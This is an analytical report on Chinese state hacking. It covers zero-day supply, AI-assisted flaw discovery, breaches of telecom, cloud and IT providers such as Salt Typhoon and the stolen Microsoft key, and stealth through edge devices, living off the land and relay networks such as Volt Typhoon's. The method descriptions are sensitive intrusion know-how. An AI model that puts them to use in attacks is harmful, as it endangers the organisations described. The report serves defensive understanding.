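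Counts of zero-days are no more conclusive. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more of them, probably because of the new rules, but it had less than a year of data. Google's later figures do not show a steady rise. It linked Chinese espionage groups to 12 zero-days in 2023 and at least 10 in 2025, which was double the 2024 count. Google counted 90 zero-days worldwide in 2025, and no other state's espionage groups used as many as China's. But these figures include only detected attacks, and a few more discoveries could change the trend.

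Recorded Future suggests that China used fewer zero-days after 2023 because it was stockpiling them for a crisis, but acknowledges that poor visibility could explain part of the decline. The stockpiling theory is also hard to disprove, because a rise in use could be explained as China drawing on its stockpile. A large stockpile would also be hard to maintain, because software makers find and fix flaws over time.

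If CNNVD's suppliers meet their quotas, the MSS gets 141 critical flaws a year from them alone, about 14 times the number of zero-days that Google linked to Chinese espionage groups in 2025. The rest may be unusable, in software that nobody wants to attack, or in use but undetected. Public figures are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

Many Chinese intrusions, including the Salt Typhoon ones that investigators could explain, do not need a zero-day. Using a known flaw also saves a zero-day for a harder target. Charrier and colleagues find that Chinese groups are getting faster at building exploits for newly announced flaws and sharing them with each other. A company that installs fixes within hours is much less exposed to these exploits than one that waits a month.

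A single zero-day can let hackers into thousands of systems. Dutch military intelligence found that Chinese hackers used one flaw to get into at least 20,000 FortiGate firewalls in 2022 and 2023. They infected 14,000 of them in the two months before Fortinet, the maker, announced the flaw, when prompt updating could not have helped. The Dutch finding does not show where the hackers got the flaw.

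### 360 and AI-assisted discovery

China has been trying to automate this work since 2017, when it started a series of contests for software that finds, exploits and fixes flaws. In early 2026 the company 360 said its system of cooperating AI agents had helped it find nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them severe. The system had contributed to about half of the company's discoveries at the Tianfu Cup, where 360 came first, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic, which had just restricted it to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

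Outsiders can check only a few of 360's discoveries. The company says its AI took minutes to find a flaw in Microsoft Office that everyone had missed for about eight years. The flaw is real, and Microsoft fixed it in April 2026, but the speed is 360's own claim. Simonovich also notes that Microsoft considered attacks on the flaw less likely than 360's promotion implied. 360 also claimed a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. 360 may have found it independently, but Microsoft's credit is not evidence that it did.

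Benincasa thinks 360's system is significant but closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up particular stages of the search, than to Mythos. When 360 later presented a model as China's answer to Mythos, its founder put Chinese capability 20–30% behind that of American models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. He also claimed 3,432 discoveries, of which the government had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The others may be false alarms, duplicates or reports still waiting for review.

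Chinese AI in this field is worth taking seriously despite 360's marketing. In August 2026 an AI agent from Fudan University in Shanghai ranked second in the world on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce real software flaws. It succeeded 91.2% of the time, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but it is similar to turning a newly announced flaw into an attack.

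AI could ease the main limit on the reporting system, the short time the government has to turn a flaw into an exploit. If that work takes hours instead of months, even a week's notice becomes valuable. AI also helps software makers, who can search their own code for flaws before attackers do. Mozilla said that Mythos helped it find more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser. Well-maintained software may therefore become harder to attack, while neglected appliances and slow updates become more dangerous. An AI developer can check its own code with the best models available, but it still depends on the makers of its firewalls and VPN gateways to check theirs.

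## Reaching targets through telecoms, cloud and service providers

Even a company that updates its own software within hours relies on other firms to carry its calls, host its email and manage its computers. Chinese state hackers have been breaking into such providers for more than a decade, because one provider can give them access to hundreds of customers. The best-known campaigns hit IT outsourcing companies, Microsoft's email service, suppliers of remote-access software, and phone companies.

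### What a break-in at a provider gives the hackers

Some providers have access to their customers' systems. An IT support company, for example, usually has administrator accounts on its customers' servers to install updates and fix faults. A hacker who steals one of those logins can use it, and to the customer the activity looks like the supplier's own work. If the company uses the same login for many customers, the hacker can get into all of their systems.

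Other providers already hold their customers' data. A phone company has call records and rough locations, and an email host stores messages. A hacker inside the provider can read this data without entering the customer's network, so the customer's own security tools don't detect the intrusion.

| What the hackers get | What it lets them do | What the customer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator logins | Enter customers' machines as if they were the supplier | Restrict and record the supplier's sessions |
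| API keys, which let one program give orders to another | Control machines or cloud accounts that the supplier manages | Limit what each key can do and replace keys often |
| A signing key | Pose as any user whose account accepts the key | Watch for unusual access, if the provider supplies the logs |
| Call records and network traffic | See who talks to whom, and read anything unencrypted | Encrypt calls and messages, which still leaves the call records exposed |

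### Cloud Hopper

APT10, the group that American prosecutors tie to the MSS's Tianjin bureau, specialized in hacking managed service providers, the companies that run other firms' IT. The consultancy PwC and defense company BAE Systems exposed its campaign against them in April 2017 and called it Cloud Hopper. The name is a little misleading, because the hackers mostly targeted outsourcing companies rather than the big public clouds.

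The attackers typically got in by sending emails that had infected attachments and seemed to come from someone the recipient knew. They then stole administrators' passwords and used them to log in to customers' machines. They often moved the stolen files back through the provider's network before sending them out, and this transfer could look like ordinary traffic between a customer and its supplier.

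In their December 2018 indictment of two alleged APT10 members, prosecutors say the group broke into one provider with an office in New York and through it reached customers in at least 12 countries, in industries from banking to mining. In 2019 Reuters identified eight large providers that the hackers had breached, including IBM, Fujitsu and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It also reported that providers had kept information from affected customers, partly because they feared lawsuits.

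Investigators found the pattern by comparing break-ins at several companies. A single customer might notice a strange login from its supplier, but it could not see the same hackers using that supplier to break into other customers. Nobody has published a complete list of the victims or a reliable account of what they lost. Some customers may never have learned that they were victims, because providers were reluctant to talk.

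### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that its other parts accept in place of a password. The service signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make a valid token for any account the key covers, without the user's password or a second login check.

In May 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using a stolen Microsoft key this way. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

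Microsoft issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, such as personal Outlook addresses. The key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic system to replace them. Microsoft's email service also failed to check that a token for a government mailbox carried the right kind of signature. Avoiding either mistake would have prevented the key from being used to get into State Department mailboxes.

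The State Department discovered the theft in June, when an alert its analysts had written went off. The alert relied on a log of who opens which messages. Microsoft charged extra for that log at the time, so many other customers could not have run the same check. Microsoft has since made the log more widely available.

It is still unknown how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that a crashing system had saved a copy in an error file, which the hackers later found on the company's internal network. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had found no error file containing the key. It also suspects a link to a 2021 break-in by the same group, which began with the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, but it gave the Board no specific evidence for this.

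Researchers at the security firm Wiz argued that the key could also have given access to services such as Teams and OneDrive. Microsoft called this speculative, and there is no public evidence that the hackers tried this.

The Board called the intrusion "preventable" and blamed a poor security culture at Microsoft. It also questioned other large cloud companies and found that they used protections against this kind of theft that Microsoft lacked.

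### Silk Typhoon and the US Treasury

In March 2025 Microsoft reported that, since late 2024, Silk Typhoon had been stealing API keys and passwords from companies that manage sensitive logins, cloud applications or cloud data. The group then used them to get into the systems of those companies' customers, where it looked for material on American government policy and law enforcement investigations.

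The US Treasury was one victim of this kind of attack. It used software from BeyondTrust, an American company, that lets support staff control a user's computer remotely. According to BeyondTrust, hackers used a zero-day in another firm's application to get into one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. There they obtained a key to its remote support service, and they used that key against 17 customers.

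BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity in early December 2024 and told the Treasury on 8 December. According to an internal Treasury report obtained by Bloomberg, the hackers got into more than 400 computers, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's, and over 3,000 files. They focused on staff who worked on sanctions and international affairs. They did not get into the department's email or classified systems.

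In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, the freelance hacker, over the intrusion into its network and described him as affiliated with the MSS. The FBI lists Silk Typhoon as one of the names for Yin's activity. Security firms disagree about what that name covers, so the people who attacked the Treasury may not have carried out the other supplier attacks. Outsiders know little about what happened to BeyondTrust's 16 other affected customers.

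In August 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike described two similar cases in which hackers reached Microsoft customers without having to defeat Microsoft's own defenses. It attributed both to a group that overlaps with Silk Typhoon. In one, the hackers broke into a company that sells software over the internet and stole the secret its application used to log in to customers' Microsoft accounts, which let them read those customers' email. In the other, they breached a reseller of Microsoft's services that had standing administrator rights over its customers' accounts.

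### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon targeted phone and internet companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the FBI dates the campaign to 2019, while the August 2025 advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI and foreign partners dates it to 2021 or earlier.

The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic within and between networks. The agencies report that the hackers took over routers regardless of who owned them, because even a company they had no interest in could give them a path to one they did. They then crossed into other networks over the private links between providers, or between a provider and its customers. Both ends normally trust these links. The hackers changed the settings on some routers to copy passing traffic or reroute it. Some of their changes also made their activity appear in the logs to come from inside the network.

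Jen Easterly, who directed CISA until January 2025, said her agency first noticed the group on federal government networks. That helped investigators get to a server the hackers had rented, which led them to the wider campaign.

Published counts of the victims measure different things:

- By December 2024 the White House had identified nine American telecom companies, Fortune (2024) reported.
- In August 2025 the FBI gave a figure of more than 200 American companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).
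- The FBI had also notified at least 600 organizations that the group was interested in their systems, according to Defense One (2025). Interest is not the same as a break-in.

Orion Policy Institute's September 2026 summary, *APT Profile*, still uses the 2025 figure of about 80 countries. The public count has therefore hardly changed in a year, though this may be mainly because new victims have not been announced.

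The amount of stolen data is just as uncertain. Fortune reported in 2025 that the hackers stole more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. SOFX, a military and security news site, refers to the records of tens of millions of Americans. Both could be true, because "more than a million" is a minimum.

It is also unclear whether the hackers have gone. In December 2024, officials did not know how much access the hackers still had (Fortune, 2024). By the following spring, industry representatives were saying that the networks were clean, but people who knew about the investigations told Nextgov/FCW that they were not convinced (*FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms*, 2025). The FBI's top cyber official, Brett Leatherman, called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant" (CyberScoop,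 *Top FBI cyber official*), but dormant hackers may still be able to become active again. In February 2026, another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, described Salt Typhoon as a continuing threat to government and business (CyberScoop, 2026) and said the group persistently targets vulnerable older systems (SC Media).

The Cyber Safety Review Board might have answered some of these questions. It had started to investigate Salt Typhoon, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 before they could report.

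### The wiretap systems

American phone companies must be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. Salt Typhoon reached the systems some carriers use for this, according to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*. A list of the people under surveillance might be more useful to a counterintelligence service like the MSS than the calls themselves, because it could reveal which Chinese agents the FBI had found. US officials have confirmed that the hackers copied some information covered by court orders, but they have not disclosed whose.

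In February 2026 the FBI found unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network held personal details of people under investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). ComplexDiscovery reported that the hackers got in through a commercial internet provider whose systems connect to the network. Investigators suspected Salt Typhoon, but SOFX noted that nobody had formally named a group. If the investigators are right, Salt Typhoon has reached American surveillance data through a telecom company twice.

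### How T-Mobile expelled the intruders

T-Mobile, one of the three largest American mobile carriers, seems to have fared much better than its competitors. In autumn 2024, its engineers saw unauthorized users running commands on its routers. Jeff Simon, the company's security chief, told Bloomberg that the commands were not obviously malicious but seemed to be mapping the network, in an interview republished by Insurance Journal (2024).

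The intruders had come from another carrier's network. After months of searching for signs of the hackers, the security team traced the traffic to a router that the other carrier owned, according to eSecurity Planet's *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that Simon and three colleagues then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable.

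Simon (2024), in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies*, wrote that the hackers who targeted T-Mobile got no calls, texts or other sensitive customer data. He credited barriers between parts of the network, close monitoring, and a second login check for all staff. He could not say for certain at the time that the hackers were Salt Typhoon, although later reports treat them as such. Almost all of this comes from T-Mobile, which had a strong incentive to present the episode as a success.

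### The House report on Chinese carriers

*Stranger Pings*, an August 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on China, suggests that three state-owned Chinese carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom) might have helped make Salt Typhoon possible. Between 2019 and 2022 the American telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), denied or revoked their licenses to offer certain services. The FCC's orders did not cover the companies' equipment in American data centers or their direct connections to American networks, so they kept both.

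The evidence for this continuing presence is good, since it includes subpoenaed company records and eight interviews under oath. China Mobile's American subsidiary listed 39 connection points in 27 facilities. One witness described the subsidiary as little more than a sales team, and its headquarters in Hong Kong approved its orders for data center space. A compliance official at China Unicom's subsidiary told the committee he could not guarantee that the parent company would obey American law.

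The link to Salt Typhoon is much weaker. The committee found that China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to the hackers' servers between 22 and 25 September 2024. A large international carrier appears in routes to many kinds of servers, so the count would be more informative alongside the same figure for its competitors. Insurance Journal (2026) wrote that the carriers' connections may have enabled the campaign, but the committee accepts that the routing data do not definitively tie China Mobile to it. The committee also does not allege that the company's American staff knew about the hacking.

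The committee also counted 108,891 cases between January 2018 and May 2025 in which Chinese or Hong Kong networks announced American internet addresses without permission. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and other networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them, so a false one can pull traffic onto the wrong network, where someone could copy it. The committee calls these cases hijacks but acknowledges that some may have been mistakes.

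It describes a surge in September 2024, when Salt Typhoon was becoming public. That month had 1,305 cases, 49 of them involving China Mobile. This was close to the monthly average for the whole period, which was about 1,220 cases, 47 of them involving China Mobile, based on the committee's totals. The data are a good reason to make internet routing more secure, but they do not show unusual activity during Salt Typhoon.

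China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", Defense One reported. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, gives a more detailed reply. It quotes Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign researchers widely regard as part of the MSS. Li argued that nobody had demonstrated a causal link, and noted that published analyses trace the intrusions to known software flaws, stolen accounts and the telecom operators' own connections.

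Li is largely right about the missing link, even though the think tank has an obvious interest in the matter. But Li is wrong that the committee provided no routing records, because they are the core of the committee's case. Li may not have read the report, since Chen calls it "upcoming" and relies on Bloomberg's account.

USTelecom, the American carriers' trade group, has also opposed a broad ban on connecting to Chinese carriers, according to Chen. Under such a ban, its members would have to find other ways to exchange traffic with China. But the Chinese companies can make false routing announcements from abroad without American licenses or even equipment in the United States.

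### An earlier American warning

Two years before Salt Typhoon became public, a June 2022 study commissioned by the US agency CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks and warned that someone anywhere in the world could readily compromise them. CISA withheld the study from the public for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

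Senator Ron Wyden, who pushed for the study's release, says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. This seems too optimistic, since the hackers had by then been at work for about three years, according to the FBI. One of the weaknesses the study described was in SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange information about calls. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get in. Earlier publication might still have prompted the carriers to look for intruders sooner, and cutting the hackers' access by two years would have helped a good deal.

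### Skill and avoidable mistakes

The providers' mistakes explain much of the hackers' success. One of the flaws that Salt Typhoon exploited dates from 2018, so some carriers had left it unpatched for years. Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said that at one company a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers. Microsoft had kept an old key in service and failed to check which accounts it gave access to.

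But the hackers still had to find these mistakes and know how to exploit them. Storm-0558 had to obtain the key, realize that government mailboxes would accept it, and forge tokens without Microsoft noticing. Salt Typhoon's hackers knew telecom equipment well enough to change the settings on working routers without alerting their operators. The hackers who reached the Treasury through BeyondTrust used a zero-day, which prompt updates would not have stopped.

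Hindsight also exaggerates the role of mistakes. Any large network has some old equipment and forgotten accounts, so investigators who look for an avoidable error after a break-in will usually find one. A better test is whether similar companies with better security avoided break-ins.

T-Mobile is the closest thing to such a test, and its case suggests that good monitoring makes a big difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair because, as Simon pointed out, T-Mobile has few landline networks and operates almost only in the United States, so it had less to defend than AT&T or Verizon. The hackers may also have reached it later and had less time. Avoidable mistakes are probably the main reason there were so many victims, while the hackers' skill does more to explain how long they stayed.

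### From phone networks to a well-defended cloud

Salt Typhoon's success against phone companies is a poor guide to how it would do against a well-defended cloud provider. Phone companies run equipment accumulated over several decades and many mergers, and much of it cannot run modern security software. They also have to connect to their competitors' networks so that customers can call each other. A big cloud provider controls more of its own hardware and software and can update thousands of machines at once.

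The 2023 theft from Microsoft is more relevant evidence and less reassuring. Microsoft had far more security specialists than a typical phone company, yet hackers still stole a key that gave them access to government mailboxes. This is only one case, and Microsoft says it has since moved its signing keys into hardware that makes them much harder to steal. But centralization also means that a single mistake can expose more customers. Storm-0558 got into 22 organizations with one key, whereas Salt Typhoon had to break into carriers one at a time.

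Hackers can also attack the companies around a cloud provider instead of the provider itself, as they did in the cases CrowdStrike described. Each outside application that a customer lets into its cloud account adds a supplier that hackers could exploit, however good the cloud provider's own security is. This may be the most practical route into a well-run cloud, because the weakest of those suppliers could be a small firm with no security team.

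A forged token or a stolen application secret is enough to read an ambassador's email, which gives a spy most of what they need. Copying a very large file, such as a model's weights, from a restricted machine is harder, because few accounts have permission to do it and the transfer may set off an alarm. None of these campaigns is publicly known to have involved that kind of theft from a major cloud provider, so they are weaker evidence about the safety of model weights in a rented data center than about the safety of an AI developer's email.

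## Staying hidden inside a network

Spies who want to keep collecting information from a network have to stay in it unnoticed. Chinese state hackers could do this for years even with fairly simple methods. The best early evidence is Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which tied a hacking group to the PLA's Unit 61398 and covered 141 victims in 20 industries. The hackers kept their access for an average of 356 days across the 91 victims for which Mandiant could measure it. Their longest stay was 1,764 days, or almost five years. They took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organization in ten months.

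APT1 relied on phishing, emails that trick people into opening an infected file or giving up a password. One of its hackers, who called himself DOTA, registered dozens of email accounts for it. The group used more than 40 families of malware and controlled the infected machines through at least 937 servers over two years, according to *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013). The hackers made little effort to hide their location when they logged in to those servers. In 97% of the 1,905 logins Mandiant observed, they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to Simplified Chinese.

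APT1 reused so much that defenders could use what they learned from one victim to protect the next. Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators, such as domain names and digital fingerprints of malware files, that any company could look for on its own network. It expected the hackers to change their methods in response. Chinese groups have since changed how they get in, what they do inside and how they route their traffic, all of which makes lists of indicators less useful.

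### Getting in through edge devices

Hackers who attack an edge device, such as a firewall or VPN gateway, don't need an employee to make a mistake, so email filters and phishing training don't stop them. Recorded Future's *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) found that over 85% of the zero-days Chinese state groups were known to have used since 2021 were in internet-facing appliances.

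Hackers can also avoid much of the monitoring inside a network by working from edge devices. Companies usually watch their laptops and servers with security software that records which programs run and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Many edge devices can't run this software and keep few logs of their own. A hacker who controls one may also be able to collect employees' passwords as they log in.

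Exploits for these devices are fairly cheap. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares the prices brokers advertise. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $100,000 for a way to take over a Cisco or Fortinet device remotely, and $5–7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without its owner doing anything. China's agencies may pay different prices, but the gap suggests that a hacker can afford to lose an edge-device exploit if someone discovers it.

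In 2023 hackers used a zero-day in Barracuda's email security appliance, which companies buy partly to block phishing. Recorded Future says the hackers repeatedly targeted organizations in semiconductors, public health and AI.

Installing updates promptly would have stopped some of the other attacks. Ivanti, which makes VPN gateways, fixed one flaw on 11 February 2025, and the group UNC5221 began exploiting it about a month later, according to TrendAI. But Ivanti at first judged that attackers could not use it to run their own code, so customers had little reason to hurry. The group's tools for Ivanti devices include a program that deletes selected log entries. Intruders also stole the cookies that keep employees logged in, which let them open internal applications without passing a second login check.

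### Living off the land

Antivirus software mainly looks for malicious files and behavior. Hackers can leave it little to detect by using stolen passwords and a system's own administrative tools, a practice called living off the land. An intruder with an administrator's password can list machines, create accounts and copy files with the same tools the real administrator uses. The company can't simply block those tools, because its IT staff need them.

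Defenders have to look for activity that is unusual for the account's owner, such as an accountant's login being used to search through servers. This is much harder than matching a file against a list. If a company has 1,000 administrator sessions a day and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, its staff must check ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year, to catch an intruder who may log in only a few times.

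The method also limits hackers to what the stolen account and the installed tools allow. Chinese groups still use malware when they need it, and much of it is now open source. Recorded Future points out that open-source tools make it harder to tell groups apart and let hackers save their best custom malware for targets that need it.

### Relay networks

Once defenders knew the addresses of APT1's servers, they could block them. Most Chinese groups now hide behind relay networks made up largely of hacked home routers and other small devices, according to NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from agencies in ten countries. A hacker connects to an entry point, often a rented server, and the network passes the traffic through several hacked devices. The last device is usually in the same region as the target, so to a company in Ohio,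 the intruder may look like someone nearby using home broadband.

Blocking known bad addresses works poorly against these networks because the devices keep changing as owners update or replace them, and several groups may share one network. The NCSC advises companies at higher risk to let only approved addresses connect to their VPN. This is easier for a company whose staff mostly work from known locations.

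These are the main networks that researchers and officials have described:

| Network | Known users | Earliest known activity | What it consists of | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor Train | Flax Typhoon | May 2020 | Over 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices | FBI disrupted it in September 2024 |
| KV-botnet | Several groups, including Volt Typhoon | February 2022 | Mainly obsolete Cisco and Netgear routers | FBI disrupted it in December 2023 |
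| JDY, once part of KV-botnet | Several groups, including Volt Typhoon | 2023 or earlier | Over 1,500 routers, firewalls and other devices, used for scanning | Survived and grew |
| QTFY's system | Several groups | Unclear, but QTFY dates from 2018 or earlier | Commercial proxy services and hacked devices | US seized some of its domains in August 2026 |
| Silent Train | Volt Typhoon | November 2023 | Short-lived chains of hacked devices | Still active in October 2026 |

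Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, ran Raptor Train. The Justice Department says the hackers known as Flax Typhoon worked for the company, and that Raptor Train's operators tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting the network. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the American telecom company Lumen, found that the network had an advanced control system that let more hackers take part and gave them more time for break-ins. The hackers' targets included military, government and university networks in the United States and Taiwan. The researchers suspected that the operators also planned to use the network to knock websites offline, but had not seen them do so.

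QTFY, the group that works for a company in Nanjing, partly avoids having to hack thousands of routers by buying subscriptions to a commercial service that people in China use to get around government internet censorship. The hackers' traffic then mixes with that of ordinary customers watching videos. According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), QTFY's clients include both the MSS and the PLA.

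A shared service is also a weak point. Black Lotus Labs argues that shutting down one supplier can set back several hacking campaigns at once. But clients can switch suppliers, and the networks' long lives suggest that the authorities are slow to find them. Raptor Train ran for more than four years before the FBI disrupted it.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the clearest example of a group combining all these methods. Microsoft and the governments of five English-speaking countries exposed it in May 2023. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), it had been breaking into communications, transport, water and other organizations in Guam and the mainland United States since mid-2021. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years, which would put its first break-ins in early 2019 or before. It relied heavily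 on stolen logins and built-in tools, and routed its traffic through the KV-botnet.

The FBI removed the KV-botnet's malware from hundreds of American routers in an operation announced on 31 January 2024, as AllSides' *US disrupts Chinese hacking campaign targeting critical infrastructure, officials say* (2024) reports. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates, so hackers could infect them again. The security company SecurityScorecard later said that Volt Typhoon had compromised 30% of the visible Cisco routers of two old models in about a month, according to Computer Weekly. By September 2024 the group was sending traffic through hacked routers in New Caledonia, in the South Pacific (Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024)).

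The related JDY network also recovered. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* reports that it went quiet for about fifteen days after researchers first described it. By June 2026 it had grown from 650 devices to more than 1,500, and its operators were scanning for new flaws within hours of their announcement, The Next Web reported. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a centrally controlled scanner that continuously maps services exposed to the internet.

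Volt Typhoon had already begun building a better replacement before the FBI acted. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), published on 28 October, describes a system the researchers had watched since November 2023. For each operation, the hackers link several hacked devices into a chain, which can take less than two minutes. They use the chain against one target, then clean up and discard it. Sessions last about four hours on average, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The FBI can't take down Silent Train as it did the KV-botnet, because the next chain will consist of different devices.

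The hackers used these chains to exploit at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth, in systems that manage other machines. One was Versa Director, which telecom and internet companies use to run their customers' networks. A hacker who controls such a system doesn't need to move from machine to machine, the step at which defenders often have their best chance of noticing an intruder. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) reports that investigators also found malware that ran only in memory, misuse of built-in file transfer features, and altered or missing logs.

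Researchers at a second company, Cisco, described a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train's. The group exploited one of the same zero-days and installed malware that steals the keys protecting network traffic.

Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including satellite operators, defense contractors and emergency services. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Energy Department facilities were also affected. The total number of victims is unknown because the researchers saw only part of the activity.

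Volt Typhoon's purpose is somewhat disputed. In 2023 Microsoft judged, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Its choice of targets supports this, since water and power utilities usually have few secrets worth years of effort. The most frequent targets of Silent Train were in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases and supply networks. But Michael Horka, who led the research, has also seen the hackers steal documents about military operations. He told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that he thinks they are both spying and preparing for sabotage. That seems right, because the same passwords and network maps are useful for both. No public case shows the group causing physical damage, so the argument that it plans sabotage depends on judgments about its intentions.

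China denies being behind Volt Typhoon. In April 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity center claimed that the group was a criminal ransomware gang. That claim fits the evidence poorly, because ransomware gangs demand money and the published accounts of Volt Typhoon's intrusions describe years of quiet access. A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly admitted responsibility at a meeting in Geneva and linked the attacks to American support for Taiwan. That account relies on how the Americans at the meeting interpreted vague remarks.

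It is less clear which Chinese agency directs the group. American advisories call it state-sponsored without naming one. The PLA is a reasonable guess because the targets have military value. The relay networks offer little evidence either way, since several Chinese groups used the KV-botnet.

### BRICKSTORM and the meaning of dwell time

UNC5221, the group behind the BRICKSTORM malware, often starts with appliances that companies leave out of their equipment lists and central logs, according to TechRadar's *Under the radar*. It then moves to the VMware servers that run a company's virtual machines.

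The hackers went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many victims didn't keep their logs that long, so Google's investigators often couldn't tell how the break-in had begun. A company that doesn't know this may remove the malware without fixing the weakness that let the hackers in.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Use 'BRICKSTORM' Backdoor to Breach US Firms* reports that the group read the email of key people at its victims. The group also looked for ways into the victims' customers (The Stack). A year inside a network would also give hackers time to learn which employees can copy a company's most valuable files and what size of transfer would set off an alarm.

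The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days is only slightly longer than APT1's 356 days, but defenders now find intrusions much faster, which suggests that Chinese hackers have become better at staying hidden. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Mandiant counted how long APT1 kept its access, while the BRICKSTORM figure is the time until discovery. In 2012, the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated lasted 243 days before discovery. Assured (2025), a cybersecurity publication, puts the recent average at 11 days for attacks in general. That average includes ransomware attacks, which criminals reveal themselves when they demand payment, but 393 days is still exceptional.

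Averages like this include only intrusions that someone eventually found, so the true average is longer if the most careful hackers are still inside. Silent Train complicates the measure further, because its users may spend only minutes or hours in a network at a time. If they keep passwords that still work and come back months later, a company could have had an intruder for years with almost no chance of catching one in the act.

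### Shared tools and attribution

Chinese groups share malware as well as relay networks. One shared tool is ShadowPad, which the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2017 and which lets hackers add parts for different tasks. Recorded Future says that developers of custom malware and exploits supply both PLA-linked and MSS-linked groups. In the summer of 2023, it saw the group RedHotel use ShadowPad against a Taiwanese drone maker.

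When several groups share a tool, finding it in a network is much weaker evidence of who broke in. Suppose an intrusion has five equally likely suspects, four of which use ShadowPad. Finding ShadowPad rules out one group and raises the probability for each of the other four from 20% to 25%. If only one group had the tool, finding it would identify the culprit.

Analysts can still use the choice of victims, working hours and mistakes to identify attackers, but these can mislead too. In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack described the contents of a hacker's computer and attributed it to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. TrendAI thinks the owner was more likely Chinese and was imitating North Korean methods. He read Simplified Chinese without translation tools, and he was inactive on Chinese holidays but worked on North Korean ones. His computer also held tools that matched UNC5221's attacks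 on Ivanti devices. TrendAI's explanation is persuasive, but analysts disagreed about the hacker's country even with so much of his own material.

Sharing ShadowPad is risky for the hackers because a company that learns to detect it can do so no matter which group is using it, and an investigation of one group may expose others.

### Whether Chinese hackers now match the best

Zetter points out that American officials called Volt Typhoon extremely sophisticated for years without publishing much evidence. Silent Train makes the claim more believable. The hackers reserved certain types of device for certain places in each chain, used several zero-days, and usually left before the victim noticed. Horka said he had never seen this level of security on such a scale. Lumen sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in making the hackers look impressive, but the zero-days and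 the overlap with Cisco's findings are harder to dismiss.

Other groups may be catching up. Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train* describes a relay network that another Chinese group runs without installing malware on the hacked devices, so a scan for malware would not find it.

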